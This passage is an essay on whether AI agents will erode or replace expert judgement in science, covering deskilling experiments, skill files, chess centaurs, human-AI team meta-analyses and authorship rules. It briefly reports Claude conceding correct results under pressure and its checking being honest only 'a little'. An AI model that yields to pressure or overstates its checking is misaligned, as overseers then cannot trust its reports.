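The people who asked questions about the code after the assistant wrote it scored above the average for people who had no AI. But the review *Vibe Coding* (2026) points out that some of these groups had only four or five people, too few to support a strong conclusion. People also chose their own approach, so those who asked questions may have been better learners to begin with.

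A larger set of trials found a smaller effect. In *AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance*, Liu, Christian and colleagues (2026) gave people a series of fraction problems. Some could consult GPT-5, which already had the answers, but lost access without warning before the last three problems. Among 585 people in the second trial, those who had lost the AI solved 71% of these problems and those who never had it solved 77%. The first trial found a wider gap, 57% against 74%, but its method of excluding weak participants probably exaggerated it.

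In the second trial, 61% of the people with AI said they had mainly asked it for answers, and this group solved 65% of the final problems. Those who had asked for hints solved 76%, about the same as people without AI. The session took about 15 minutes and correct answers earned no extra money, so some of the drop may come from irritation or lack of effort rather than lost skill. In the first trial, people whose AI was taken away also skipped more of the final problems.

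In *How AI Assistance Affects Human Skill Development*, Wu, Belem and Fu (2026) found a similar pattern with logic puzzles. People who did more of the reasoning themselves improved more. Participants' scores with AI also overstated what they could do without it, so a professor who judged Bob by his output would overestimate what he could do alone.

Some people learn more with AI. *Toward Measuring AI's Effects on Skill Formation* (2026) describes a trial by Contractor and Reyes in which 211 people took a supervised test without AI. Earlier access to an assistant raised scores by about a quarter of a standard deviation, and most of the gain remained a week later. The gain went mainly to people who had asked the assistant for explanations, while those who had used it to generate text lost their gains once they no longer had it. In another trial, with 117 people, ChatGPT improved essays but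 had no detectable effect on what the writers learned.

These experiments are short, but *When the Scaffold Stays On* (2026) examined records from 2018 to 2025 for 10,419 users of Codeforces, a site where programmers practise for competitions. Users whose records showed stronger signs of AI use generally improved more slowly, but this wasn't true of users who had made the rosters of elite contests that forbid AI. Strong students may use AI in ways that help them learn, or the contests may filter out students who don't.

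Experts could also lose judgement they already have. In a colonoscopy, a doctor searches the bowel for growths that might become cancer, and AI can now highlight suspicious spots on the screen. Budzyń and colleagues studied colonoscopies that 19 experienced doctors in Poland performed without AI, before and after their clinics began using it in other colonoscopies. The doctors found a precancerous growth in 28.4% of the procedures before and 22.4% after, according to the review *Augmentation or erosion?*, which notes that a change in the patients or the season might explain the fall.

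Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026), in *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*, found no such decline in Norway. They followed 13 doctors before, during and after a period of using AI. The six experienced doctors found a growth of at least 5 millimetres in 28.3% of procedures before using AI and 27.2% after they stopped. The less experienced doctors found more growths while using AI, but afterwards they did no better than before, once the researchers had adjusted for differences between patients. The trial was so small that it could have missed a moderate loss of skill. Orzeszko, Gach and colleagues (2025), in *The implementation of computer-aided detection in an initial endoscopy training*, even found that trainees who had learned with AI did better work later, though their study was retrospective and covered only six doctors.

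There is fairly good evidence that people learn less when they hand the whole task to AI, as Bob did. The evidence that AI help in general reduces learning is much weaker, because people who asked for hints or explanations often did as well as those without AI, and sometimes better. None of these studies followed anyone through years of research training or tested whether participants could catch an agent's mistakes in scientific work.

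### What students could skip

*What AI Physicists Are Missing and What They Aren’t*, a post on von Hippel's blog 4 gravitons, argues that programming a calculation teaches some of the same skills as doing it by hand, such as saying exactly what you mean and noticing how a small detail changes the result. Directing an AI agent still takes those skills but teaches them badly, because nobody can predict what an agent will do with an instruction. The post is answering the objection that students may be able to skip debugging, since they already become competent scientists without doing the long hand calculations that Leonhard Euler did in the 1700s.

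A student can get some of that practice back. The professor in Karamanis's story tells both students to think about what the answer should look like before they look at the output. Bob could do that with an agent's output too, and if he wrote down his prediction first, he would find out when his intuition was wrong.

Another objection is that Bob may have learned to supervise agents, which could be the more useful skill. In the story he doesn't, because the agent introduces bugs and fixes them itself, and Bob learns nothing about either. But a more careful Bob, who demanded cross-checks and traced each failure to its cause, might meet more instructive errors in a year than Alice does, because the agent works so much faster. Schwartz runs four or five projects at once this way and says he is constantly learning, though he already had decades of experience. A fair test would give both students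 an agent's flawed analysis and compare the share of errors each finds. The closest evidence is from the debugging questions in the Trio quiz, where the results favour Alice.

Vass's essay *The Machines Are Fine, So Is Using Them — The System Is Not!*, which came out of a conversation with Claude, blames universities for being unable to tell Alice from Bob. Vass wants them to test understanding with probing oral exams and to reject applicants who can't tell when Claude is inventing coefficients. This only moves the problem to undergraduate education, where students have the same agents and would still have to learn the skill somehow. Google DeepMind suggests that graduate training may need periods of work without agents.

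Vass calls the supply of future supervisors a "pipeline question". A shortage of people with good judgement would be a serious problem if agents still needed them, but it isn't evidence that agents will need them. That depends on whether models can acquire the judgement themselves.

### Writing the knowledge down

The simplest way to pass on an expert's judgement to an agent is to write a skill file, a document, often in plain text, that describes how to do a certain kind of task. Google DeepMind says that models know much of what is in textbooks but lack the craft that gets a cell line to grow or a simulation to run well, and that skill files can pass on some of that craft. Natasha Latysheva, a computational biologist at the company, has turned parts of her research process into such files.

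Files written by people clearly help. *SkillsBench* (2026) tested agents on tasks from several fields, and human-written files raised their success rate by 18 to 25 percentage points. When the agents wrote their own files, they did 8 to 12 points worse than with no file. More detail isn't always better. *SoK* (2026), a review of agent skills, reports that focused guidance improved results by 18.8 points, while exhaustive documentation lowered them by 2.9.

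That seems to leave people with a lasting role as authors. But *FinSkillBench* (2026), which saw similar failures on financial tasks, notes that its agents had to write a file and use it straight away, with no chance to test it. It suggests that such files might become useful if agents kept them and corrected them over many tasks. *Skill∞* (2026) has since shown that an automatic system can improve files until they beat the human ones:

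| Skill file | Tasks passed on SkillsBench |
|---|---|
| None | 45.5% |
| Written by the agent | 42.9% |
| Written by people | 56.4% |
| Improved automatically by Skill∞ | 60.7% |

Skill∞ had the best results in software engineering, media and mathematics, but not in natural science. Improving a file automatically requires a way to tell a better version from a worse one, and SkillsBench uses programs to mark its tasks. Someone with a new physics problem may have no such program.

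Skill files also can't contain knowledge that an expert can't put into words, and agents don't always follow the instructions in them. Schwartz instructed Claude never to skip a step with a phrase such as "this becomes", and to either show the calculation or say "I don't know". He found that such files made Claude's checking more honest "a little, but not enough".

### Learning from what experts do

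Models may be able to learn what experts can't explain by studying what they do. In *Large Language Models Can Explain Experts Better Than Experts Themselves*, Cho, Funk and colleagues (2026) tested this with maths lessons for young children. They used a collection of conversations in which a pupil makes a mistake, an inexperienced tutor replies, and an experienced teacher then says how they would have replied. GPT-4o studied examples and wrote down the steps the teachers seemed to follow. Cho and colleagues compared these steps with a three-step guide that earlier researchers had drawn up by interviewing expert tutors.

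The model's guide worked better than the one from the interviews. Both GPT-4o and people who had never tutored maths gave better replies when they followed it, with about 90 people trying each guide. So a model can recover at least some know-how that experts don't manage to explain. But GPT-4o also scored the replies, partly on how caring and human they sounded, although experienced tutors rated a sample as a check. The model had mainly extracted how the teachers communicated. Noticing that a formula is wrong is a different skill, which the experiment didn't test.

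The same approach might work for supervision, because every correction pairs a wrong step with an expert's response. Schwartz's prompts are one such record, and companies could train models on thousands like it. Von Hippel agrees that this data will build up, but he doubts that physicists will ever document much of how they work behind the scenes. A record of corrections would also leave out the ideas an expert dismissed without typing anything. Laboratories could give agents their old notebooks, as Google DeepMind proposes, since these may include failures that were never published.

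### Remembering past projects

A senior scientist can draw on a whole career, but a language model by default starts each session with no memory of the last. Developers work around this with notes, such as the files Claude kept during Schwartz's project. Von Hippel thinks no such method yet comes close to human memory in scope or power.

An agent could save everything it ever did, including every mistake. It is harder to recognise when an old failure bears on a new problem that looks quite different, and without that the agent won't know what to search for. Saving less doesn't avoid the problem. If Karamanis is right that the value of an afternoon's debugging can become clear three years later, an agent that keeps only what seemed important at the time will lose some of the best lessons.

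There is little direct evidence on whether agents get wiser this way. *Dynamic Agent Skills* (2026), a survey, finds that SkillsBench and similar tests mostly measure whether a skill file helps with a task, rather than how a collection of files develops over time. LifelongAgentBench puts agents through long sequences of tasks, but it wasn't designed to study skill files. Nobody seems to have tested whether an agent with records of a hundred physics projects supervises the next one better than an agent without them.

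### Practising where someone can keep score

In reinforcement learning, a model tries many answers and training strengthens whatever led to high scores. This could come closest to Alice's year, because the model learns from its own failures without anyone explaining what it did wrong. It also suits proofs and programs, which a computer can score. In most other fields, the score would have to come from slow and expensive experiments.

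*AI Can Learn Scientific Taste* (2026) tried to teach models scientific judgement by using citations as the score. One model, Scientific Judge, learned to compare two papers and pick the one with more impact. A second, Scientific Thinker, then learned to propose ideas that Scientific Judge would pick. Its ideas were rated higher for potential impact than those of the comparison models.

This is evidence that a model can learn what scientists pay attention to. It doesn't help much with recognising wrong results, because wrong papers also get cited, sometimes by people refuting them. Planting errors in sound calculations and rewarding a model for finding them would train that skill more directly. Planted errors are easy to make and score, but a model that learned to find them might still miss the errors that agents make naturally. A dropped factor of two is much easier to plant than a design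 that leaves out the relevant physics, which is where Nguyen found his agent lacking in "explanatory agency".

### What physicists expect

Schwartz thinks models are already creative enough but lack taste, a sense of which directions might lead somewhere. This casts some doubt on his forecast that they will reach PhD or postdoc level by about March 2027. On his scale, first-year students take courses and second-years do well-defined projects with established methods. More advanced students choose their own direction, decide which approximations matter and sometimes realise that the original question was wrong. Moving from coursework to a well-defined project mostly takes better technique, but the next step takes taste. Progress on the first two levels is therefore weak evidence of when models will reach the third. Schwartz isn't sure how they will reach it, but suggests that experts might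 train them, they might train themselves, or both.

His longer-term forecasts are even less precise. In Denver he predicted that language models would surpass human intelligence within five years, while in his essay he predicts that AI will outperform people in every domain in roughly ten. Chua reports that he based the Denver forecast on the number of parameters, the adjustable values inside a model, which he said grows about tenfold a year. But the number of parameters can't show whether a model has learned to tell a promising idea from a dull one.

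Matthew Ginsberg argues that asking good questions is still a human skill because it takes originality. He said at the same session that models give the consensus answer to hard questions, while physicists do their best work when they depart from the consensus. Training on citations wouldn't solve this problem and might make it worse, since it rewards ideas that the community already likes. Reinforcement learning on proofs or experiments might solve it, because a correct answer earns the same reward even if it is unpopular.

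The panel in Denver largely agreed that the human contribution was taste or good questions, and Chua notes that "good" seemed to mean interesting to humans. If that is the standard, people will always decide whether a question meets it. A model could still learn to predict what they will decide, as Scientific Judge is meant to do.

Von Hippel offers three reasons to doubt that agents will soon do physics alone: physicists don't write down many of their methods, models lack a lasting memory, and further progress may become too expensive. He calls these reasons suggestive rather than conclusive. He defers to specialists on cost and gathers that they disagree. He also rejects some popular arguments for his own side. He thinks training on existing work doesn't rule out creativity, and that unreliability needn't stop agents from doing physics alone, because human intuition is also unreliable and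 people use tools to compensate.

He had earlier suggested how an expert's intuition might work, in *Microdosing Vibe Physics* (2025). Checking every possible theory against all the evidence would take forever, so physicists rely on hunches they have tuned over a lifetime to one type of problem. He suspects that they also test those hunches far more often than a model does, dropping many ideas after a few words or before putting them into words at all. He says this is a guess from introspection. He expected companies with bigger data centres to try to make models check themselves at a similar pace. If he is right, models could gain some of an expert's judgement without anyone having to write it down.

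## Does a human supervisor still help once the machine is better?

If models do acquire an expert's judgement, supervising them could make their results worse. A supervisor who can overrule a model can replace its correct answers as well as its mistakes, so she improves the results only if she corrects more errors than she introduces.

Suppose a model produces 1,000 results and gets 50 wrong. The supervisor corrects 30 of the 50, but she also overturns 40 correct results. That leaves 20 of the model's errors and adds 40 of her own, so accuracy falls from 95% to 94%. Accuracy falls even though she corrected most of the errors and overturned only about 4% of the correct results, because the model's correct results outnumbered its errors 19 to 1.

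More generally, write *e* for the share of results the model gets wrong, *r* for the share of those that she repairs and *s* for the share of correct results that she spoils. She helps only if *e* × *r* is greater than (1 − *e*) × *s*, which works out as

*e* > *s* / (*r* + *s*)

In the example *r* is 60% and *s* is 4.2%, so she helps if the model is wrong more than about 6.6% of the time. The table shows what happens if her skill stays the same while the model improves:

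| Model's accuracy alone | Errors repaired per 1,000 results | Correct results spoiled | Accuracy after her review |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 120 | 34 | 88.6% |
| 90% | 60 | 38 | 92.2% |
| 95% | 30 | 40 | 94.0% |
| 99% | 6 | 42 | 95.4% |

A supervisor can't correct more of the AI's errors than she detects, and she may correct fewer, because noticing that an answer is wrong doesn't tell her the right one. The experts in the EduPanel study detected 44% of errors and wrongly objected to 10% of correct answers. Even if they had corrected every error they caught, overruling the AI whenever they objected would have helped only if it was wrong more than 18.5% of the time.

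This calculation treats all errors as equally bad. In the first example, the supervisor would still be worth having if the errors she fixed were, on average, over a third more harmful than the ones she introduced.

### People and engines at the chessboard

Chess players have long worked with machines that play better than they do. In 1997, world champion Garry Kasparov lost a match to IBM's computer Deep Blue. The next year he played a match in which both players could consult a chess engine, a program that evaluates positions and suggests moves. From 2005 to 2008, eight "freestyle" tournaments let people use any computers they liked.

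Laboratorium's *Passages to Ponder, Chess Edition* (2010) quotes Kasparov's account of a chess tournament in which people could play with computers. A strong player with a fairly weak laptop was too good for Hydra, a chess supercomputer. The winners were two amateurs with three computers. Kasparov thought they beat grandmasters with more powerful machines because they had a better method for getting their engines to examine positions deeply.

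The research abstract *Modeling the Centaur* states that the freestyle teams outperformed both the best humans and the best machines, but the statistics are less clear. In *Freestyle Chess Versus Computers Alone*, the computer chess expert Kenneth Regan used a newer engine to compare 850 freestyle performances with 849 by engines alone from the same years. The teams had 85 of the 100 best performances when he ranked them by how often their moves matched the newer engine's choice. When he ranked them by average error size, the teams did slightly worse than the engines. Many of the best engine performances came from matches with more thinking time, so this comparison may be unfair to the teams.

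*What are humans still good for?*, a 2013 Marginal Revolution post by the economist Tyler Cowen, says that around 2008 the best human-engine teams were better than engines alone in 90-minute chess games, but that this might no longer be true. Cowen relied largely on a discussion in an online chess forum, and he said the question needed more systematic testing. In 2017 an engine won an online freestyle tournament in which the best human-led team came third. One tournament is weak evidence too, but it fits the general pattern. For games of an hour or two, the advantage probably disappeared between 2008 and 2017, and nobody seems to have run the controlled matches that would date it more precisely.

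Cowen explains why human help faded in chess. People helped by telling an engine which moves to ignore, deciding how long it should search, and making it recheck positions where two engines disagreed. They knew which engine to trust because each had familiar weaknesses, such as misjudging blocked pawns, but these became harder to see as the engines improved. Karamanis's claim that the remaining errors get harder to spot therefore seems to have held in chess. But this made the supervisor less useful, because the errors had also become too rare for her to fix enough of them.

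### When the supervisor has days to think

Slow chess gave people an advantage for longer. In correspondence chess, players have days for each move and may use engines. Figures from CCLA, an American correspondence chess league, show how often games in the world championship final ended in a draw:

| Final | Years | Games drawn |
|---|---|---|
| 10th | 1978–1984 | 43% |
| 16th | 1999–2004 | 54% |
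| 24th | 2009–2012 | 74% |
| 30th | 2017–2019 | 93% |
| 32nd | 2020–2022 | 88% |

The figure for the 32nd final overstates how competitive it was, because one player withdrew and lost 13 games. The chess blog 200 Open Games (2023) excludes his games and one in which a player resigned a level position. That leaves three decisive games out of 119, and one-move blunders decided two of them. Tani (2026) told the international federation in *Report of the Title Tournament Commissioner* that 54% of the games in the 34th final had finished by August 2026, all of them in draws.

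Draws alone don't show that people contribute nothing, because two equally good teams could also draw every game. In the online discussion *Do humans still provide value in correspondence chess?*, one commenter suggests testing whether people help by matching 100 players who use engines against the top engines alone, but nobody there cites such a test.

Jon Edwards, who won the 32nd final, argues that people still matter. In *USA's Jon Edwards Wins the ICCF World Championship* (2023), he describes a 2017 game in which he wanted to play a bishop move that appeared to lose a knight. His engine rated the move as a mistake, even after running for days. He then made it examine a position four moves later, where White could sacrifice the bishop, and it found that White was winning. Edwards had written a book about that type of sacrifice, so he knew where to look, but he played the move only after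 the engine had confirmed his hunch.

Edwards was gloomier in a later article, *Artificial intelligence and correspondence chess*. He wrote that neural network engines had changed everything, and that the main hope left for people might be very long manoeuvres in positions where the pawns barely move. He tried this in the 32nd final and needed dozens of moves to force one pawn forward, but the game was still drawn. One of his wins in that final came from a clerical error.

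### Experiments on people working with AI

*When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) provides evidence from beyond chess. It combined the results of 106 experiments from 74 papers published between January 2020 and June 2023. Each experiment measured how well people did alone, how well an AI system did alone, and how well they did together. The experiments provided 370 comparisons on tasks such as classifying images.

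Vaccaro and colleagues combined different kinds of scores using Hedges' *g*, which is roughly the difference between two average scores divided by how much individual scores vary. A *g* of 0.2 usually counts as small and 0.5 as medium. Combinations of people and AI did better than people alone (*g* = 0.64) but worse than whichever of the two was better alone (*g* = −0.23, with a plausible range of −0.39 to −0.07).

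The average combines gains and losses. When people alone outperformed the AI alone, the combination did better than either (*g* = 0.46), but when the AI was better, the combination did worse than the AI alone (*g* = −0.54).

Vaccaro and colleagues illustrate this with a study that used the same set-up for different tasks. Participants saw the AI's answer before giving their own:

| Task | AI alone | People alone | People with AI |
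|---|---|---|---|
| Spot fake hotel reviews | 73% | 55% | 69% |
| Identify birds | 73% | 81% | 90% |

If we treat the final answers as the AI's answers after human review, people introduced 40 more errors than they corrected in every 1,000 hotel reviews. In the bird task, they corrected 170 more errors per 1,000 answers than they introduced, so they corrected at least 63% of the AI's errors. Vaccaro and colleagues hypothesize, plausibly, that people who are better than the AI are also better at judging when to trust it.

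These results apply mainly to systems in which a person makes the final decision after seeing the AI's output, which made up more than 95% of those studied. About 85% of the comparisons involved choosing from a fixed set of options. When participants had to create something, such as text or an image, people and AI together did slightly better than either alone, though the difference could be due to chance. The only three experiments that gave people and AI separate parts of the task in advance also found a small benefit that could be due to chance.

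*Fostering human learning is crucial for boosting human–AI synergy* (2025), a response to the meta-analysis, argues that researchers should test how people learn to work with AI. A person who never finds out which of her corrections were wrong can't easily learn to make fewer of them. Some of the losses may therefore come from inexperience rather than a lasting limit on what people can add.

The experiments in the 2024 meta-analysis mostly used older kinds of AI, but newer experiments with generative AI show the same pattern. Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2026), in *AutoAnalysis*, collected 1,955 comparisons from 420 papers, drawing partly on earlier reviews of research in medicine, education and software. People with AI again did better than people alone (*g* = 0.53), but worse than the better of the two alone (*g* = −0.35, or −0.20 without outliers). Results were better in experiments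 that divided the work between people and AI, although those experiments may have differed in other ways.

Only 171 of the comparisons, from 54 experiments, included the AI working alone. The rest can show that people do better with AI, but not whether adding a person improves on the AI alone, which is what matters for supervision. Results also varied so much between experiments that a hospital can't use the average to predict whether its doctors would improve on a particular model's diagnoses.

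Two studies from 2025 show why it matters which answers people review. In Recchia and colleagues' study, freelancers judged all of GPT-4's answers and scored slightly lower than if they had accepted every one. People in Jain and colleagues' study improved on an AI fact-checker by judging only the sentences where it was least confident. The AI was wrong on about 40% of those sentences, so people had many more errors to fix for each correct answer they could spoil.

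### What carries over to research

A research supervisor may never learn whether she was right to overrule an agent, whereas a chess game has a clear winner and players can repeat the experiment thousands of times. Nguyen recorded no case in which his own intuition was wrong, so his project can't show how many correct results a supervisor would wrongly overrule. Researchers could measure this by giving supervisors a mixture of correct results and planted errors, then counting the errors they fix and the correct results they overrule.

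The chess result also depends on the engine being better at the whole game. Agents may be better than experts at long calculations but worse at choosing an approximation. Schwartz and Nguyen were better than the agents at the points where they stepped in, which makes their projects more like the bird task than the hotel reviews. As models improve, an expert who steps in could make the calculation worse but still improve the choice of approximation. Decades of experience don't guarantee an advantage even in choosing what to test, as Peltz found when neither of the drugs he picked worked and two of Co-Scientist's did.

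Unlike most of the people in these experiments, a scientist can often test her suspicion before acting on it, as Edwards did. In the example at the start, the supervisor objected to 70 results and was wrong about 40 of them. Suppose she runs an independent check on each of the 70, the check is right 19 times out of 20, and she overturns only the results that fail it. She still repairs about 28 errors but spoils only two correct results, so accuracy rises to about 97.7% instead of falling to 94%. Her suspicions are no more accurate than before, and checking them takes time, but most of the false ones no longer lead her to overturn correct results.

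Asking the agent whether it is sure would not be an independent check. Claude tended to give in when Schwartz pressed it, so a mistaken supervisor could make the agent abandon a correct result just by questioning it.

How much a supervisor can help also depends on how much time she has. Cowen noted that people had long been useless to a chess engine in games lasting a minute or less, but could still help it in correspondence games. A scientist who has a week to check each of an agent's results is closer to a correspondence player. If she has to approve hundreds a day, she will have little time to test her doubts.

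Chess suggests that machines can also learn to choose what to check, which is a different job from overruling answers. In Marginal Revolution's *Is the age of man-machine cooperation over in chess?* (2018), Cowen pointed out that people in the original teams mostly chose between engines rather than overruling them. He thought this job might return once there were several engines as strong as AlphaZero, Google DeepMind's chess program. Such engines did appear, but Marginal Revolution's *“Centaur chess” is now run by computers* (2024) reports that a program now chooses between them. Researchers combined up to ten systems trained for different strategies, and the combination played better than AlphaZero alone.

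Chess offers no precedent for choosing a scientific question, because its rules fix the aim of the game. In *Gwern about centaurs* (avturchin, 2018), the writer Gwern argues that teams of humans and chess engines had an advantage for barely a decade, and that the idea of a lasting partnership was a false comfort. A commenter replied that nobody can easily generalise from games with limited options and complete information to everything people do. Gwern answered that people who had used chess to argue for lasting partnerships should accept the same comparison when it counts against their view. That is a fair reply to those people, but it doesn't show that a machine that wins at a fixed game can also decide which scientific questions are worth answering.

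Vaccaro and colleagues tried a different division of labour in their own 2026 study. They chose the question, fixed the criteria for including papers and registered the main analyses in advance, then had AI agents find the studies and extract the numbers. They checked a sample of 30 papers at each stage themselves and had another company's model check further samples. That model found no incorrect averages, standard deviations or sample sizes in the 30 papers whose extracted data it checked. Vaccaro and colleagues warn that these checks were small and that different models may make similar errors. They would need a larger independent audit to know whether reading all 420 papers themselves would have corrected more errors than it introduced.

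## Would expert supervision be wanted even if the models were always right?

If a model never makes a mistake, every change a supervisor makes to its results introduces an error. She might still have reasons to stay involved. Somebody has to take responsibility for the paper, and she may want to understand the result and choose what to study next. She also needs some way of knowing that the model is always right.

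### Who answers for a paper

Most physicists and mathematicians post their papers on arXiv, an online repository, before a journal reviews them. In January 2023 arXiv decided that an AI program could not be an author because it can't take responsibility for a paper's contents or agree to arXiv's terms and conditions (announcement reposted by the library and publishing association UKSG, 2023). The rule still stands, and everyone who signs a paper takes full responsibility for all of it, however they produced it.

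Hogg cites similar rules from two bodies that advise journals, the Committee on Publication Ethics and the International Committee of Medical Journal Editors. They argue partly that a model can't sign a copyright agreement, a reason he finds too legalistic. He cares more that authors can later explain why they did what they did. A language model can only reconstruct its reasons, because it doesn't remember them. He thinks a long memory might change that, but the model would still have nothing at stake, whereas people who write astronomy software have careers and reputations to lose.

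The mathematicians who worked with Google DeepMind's agent Aletheia kept to this convention. Feng, Trinh and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Autonomous Mathematics Research*, describe one paper whose mathematics the agent produced without human intervention, though people wrote the final version. According to The Decoder's *Deepmind's research AI occasionally solves what humans can't*, they did so because whoever signs a mathematics paper answers for all of it, including the citations, and only a person can do that. Lee and Seo (2026), in *Lower bounds for multivariate independence polynomials and their generalisations*, credit an agent with their key technical steps but list only themselves as authors. Companies don't always follow the convention in their own publications. *AI with Authority, from Application to Silicon* (2026) cites a mathematics paper credited to "Claude; Anthropic".

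In May 2026 arXiv introduced a one-year ban for authors if it finds "incontrovertible evidence" that they submitted a model's output without checking it, according to Times Higher Education's *Ban for authors submitting AI content ‘welcome but unenforceable’* (2026), which also reports doubts that anyone can police this at scale. MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East gives invented references and leftover chatbot comments as examples of such evidence. After the ban, arXiv will accept an author's papers only if a reputable peer-reviewed venue has accepted them first. Authors may still use models. In practice, arXiv punishes them for leaving obvious errors in a paper, not for failing to understand it. If a model never invented a reference, an author could sign its paper unread with little risk of a ban.

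### Can you answer for something you don't understand?

The *Leiden Declaration on Artificial Intelligence and Mathematics* (Alper, Barany and colleagues, 2026) holds that responsibility for correctness "remains exclusively with the human authors". But scientists already sign papers they can't fully check. A biologist, for example, may sign a paper whose statistics only her co-author can follow. Hogg points out that nobody can test everything they rely on, so scientists have to trust their co-authors, their instruments and the literature.

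A human co-author can at least follow the arguments they contributed, but when an agent does the work, perhaps nobody on the author list can. Levent Alpöge didn't understand every argument in his proof of the Riemann hypothesis, but he could vouch for it because Lean had checked it. *AI with Authority* has a sole author, who likewise takes full responsibility for mathematics that Claude produced and notes that Lean checked every mathematical claim.

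Taking responsibility for a result can mean accepting the consequences if it is wrong, which requires no understanding. The owner of a building firm is liable for a collapsed bridge even if she can't do the engineering. Taking responsibility can also mean being able to explain and defend the result, which does require understanding. If the model were always right, nobody would suffer the consequences of a wrong result. The need for someone to take responsibility would therefore justify asking for a signature, but the signer would need to be an expert only if people also valued the explanation.

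### An oracle that gives no reasons

Heidari and Mohseni (2026), in *Why and How to Do Science When AI Is Better at It*, argue that expert supervision would still be wanted. They imagine an oracle that answers every question correctly but never says why. They write that people should use its answers, but that nobody could explain why its vaccines worked or carry on if the oracle disappeared. So that better models won't make their argument obsolete, they assume that AI is more accurate, less biased and more efficient than people at the core tasks of science, but they don't assume that it shares human aims.

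In their view, one indispensable aim of science is "durable, collective human understanding". Scientists have it when, as a community, they can explain claims, challenge and reject them, and pass on the skills to do so. No single person has to grasp everything. Heidari and Mohseni derive a two-part test for giving a research task to AI:

- **Human understanding:** the scientific community must still be able to understand, defend and contest the resulting claims independently, and must keep the skills to do so.
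- **Human direction:** accountable people must still judge which questions matter and what the findings mean for human ends.

How much work researchers can hand over to AI depends on the field. Researchers reviewing a well-organised literature can let AI find and screen the studies, because most of the understanding comes from putting the findings together. An ethnographer can't hand over her fieldwork, because she learns through her relationship with the people she studies.

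Heidari and Mohseni would delegate checking to AI more freely than any other phase of research, as long as the researchers understand the work and any correction that affects their results. This is almost the reverse of Karamanis's arrangement, in which the agent does the calculation and the expert checks it. If AI is better at finding errors, people don't need to do the checking themselves to understand the science.

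Heidari and Mohseni also distinguish verified findings from understood ones. A finding is verified when accepted methods, such as replication or formal proof, have confirmed it, and understood when people can also explain, defend and contest it. Alpöge's proof is verified, but presumably nobody can explain all of it yet. Heidari and Mohseni want papers to state whether anyone can explain an AI-found result, and whether the papers' own arguments depend on results that nobody can explain. Funders would then pay people to work out the explanations, starting with findings that many others depend on or that would do serious harm if they were wrong.

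The framework leaves each field to decide how many unexplained findings it will accept, so a funder can't use it to work out how much to spend. It also allows people to acquire the understanding after the result, with AI's help. Heidari discloses that Claude suggested the wording of both the two-part test and the definition of understanding, which she adopted with minor changes. By her own standard, this is acceptable as long as she can defend both.

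### Lives lost to delay

If AI could find a cure years sooner, insisting that people lead the research could cause deaths. Heidari and Mohseni reply that they want to control which findings scientists record as understood, not which treatments doctors may use. Doctors used general anaesthesia for more than a century without fully knowing how it worked, and they still use lithium that way. A drug that succeeds in clinical trials could go to patients at once, while researchers work out the mechanism.

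In emergencies, they would even let AI do the research and interpret the results without humans understanding the work along the way. The stakes would have to be exceptional, a democratic process would have to approve the exception, and researchers would have to disclose it and prioritize explaining the results later.

This answers most of the objection, but it also means patients can benefit before any expert has followed the model's reasoning. Heidari and Mohseni concede that some cost remains, because money spent explaining a treatment that works can't go towards finding another. They think the expense is worthwhile partly because people who understand a treatment can anticipate and correct its consequences.

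That benefit would shrink, but not vanish, if the model were always right. A model could be right that a drug shrinks tumours when nobody had asked what the drug does to the kidneys. Someone who understood the drug might know to ask. But a good model could probably identify that gap too, so the case for spending the money would rest more on the value of understanding for its own sake and of people governing their own affairs. A patient waiting for the next treatment might reasonably care less about those values.

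### Trusting experts and trusting machines

Scientists have always depended on experts whose work they can't follow. Heidari and Mohseni cite Ortmann, who argues that relying on AI requires only that it has proved reliable. They answer that when one scientist relies on another, somebody still understands the work, and others can question that person and hold them to account. If no human understands an AI's result, the community has a gap in its knowledge.

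Heidari and Mohseni's example from mathematics is the four-colour theorem, which states that four colours are enough to colour any flat map so that no two neighbouring regions match. Appel and Haken published a proof in 1977 that relied on a computer to check more cases than any person could survey. Mathematicians argued over whether this counted as a proof. Heidari and Mohseni think mathematicians came to accept it partly because people had designed the overall strategy and could understand the program that checked the cases. An AI-generated proof may have no strategy that any human understands.

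This is a good reply if the AI only gives answers, but it is weaker if the AI can also explain them. A few specialists could supply the missing understanding by studying the model's explanation and teaching others what they learned, even if nobody had supervised the original calculation.

### Who chooses the questions?

Heidari and Mohseni wouldn't hand over the choice of research questions even to an AI that knew human values perfectly. They compare this choice to an election, where people would still need to vote even if an AI could predict the winner with certainty, because the winner's authority comes from the voting. They accept that AI could propose questions and that people could delegate routine choices.

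Whether to spend more on cancer or on cosmology depends partly on what people care about, so being right about the facts doesn't settle it. Alper and colleagues worry that mathematicians will start to choose problems because machines can handle them rather than because the problems are important. That could happen even if every proof were correct.

Scientific expertise doesn't entitle anyone to decide what the public should value. Heidari and Mohseni give the public and its institutions authority over goals, and researchers authority over hypotheses, methods and interpretations. The researchers' authority is harder to justify if AI is better at those things, because overruling the AI would usually make the science worse. Heidari and Mohseni reduce this problem by asking only that researchers judge the AI's proposals by standards the researchers have set, give reasons for what they adopt,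 and reject proposals openly.

### People as the end

Hogg argues for keeping people involved for a different reason, which is that in astrophysics people are always the ends and never merely the means. A professor should employ a graduate student because the student will benefit from the work, not because the work needs doing. He thinks the results of astrophysics have no practical use, apart from the search for asteroids that might hit the Earth, and that it makes no practical difference whether the universe is 13.77 or 13.79 billion years old.

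Hogg even claims that astrophysicists don't do their work to learn the answers. He argues that anyone who can earn a PhD in the subject could make enough money elsewhere to pay several astrophysicists, who would find the answers sooner, so those who do the work themselves must want to do astrophysics. But they could still care about the answers, just as someone who solves a crossword instead of reading the printed solution still wants to get it right. Hogg admits that his claim is probably the one that the fewest of his colleagues agree with.

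He estimates that a model could eventually finish a project about 100,000 times as fast as a human team. Ten thousand copies would produce papers about a billion times as fast, and people could do little but read them. He thinks astrophysics would then die out because nobody would become an astrophysicist. He also opposes banning models, since a ban would violate academic freedom and waste money the field receives as a gift.

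Two replies to Hogg express less concern about AI. *Large language models are not the problem* (2026) separates automating astrophysics from giving astrophysicists better tools, and objects to automation mainly because it removes the human act of understanding. In *Astrophysics in the Era of Artificial Intelligence powered by Large Language Models*, Rao (2026) expects AI to do the field a lot of good, but he assumes that it can write papers and can't do original astrophysics. His optimism therefore doesn't cover a model that can do both.

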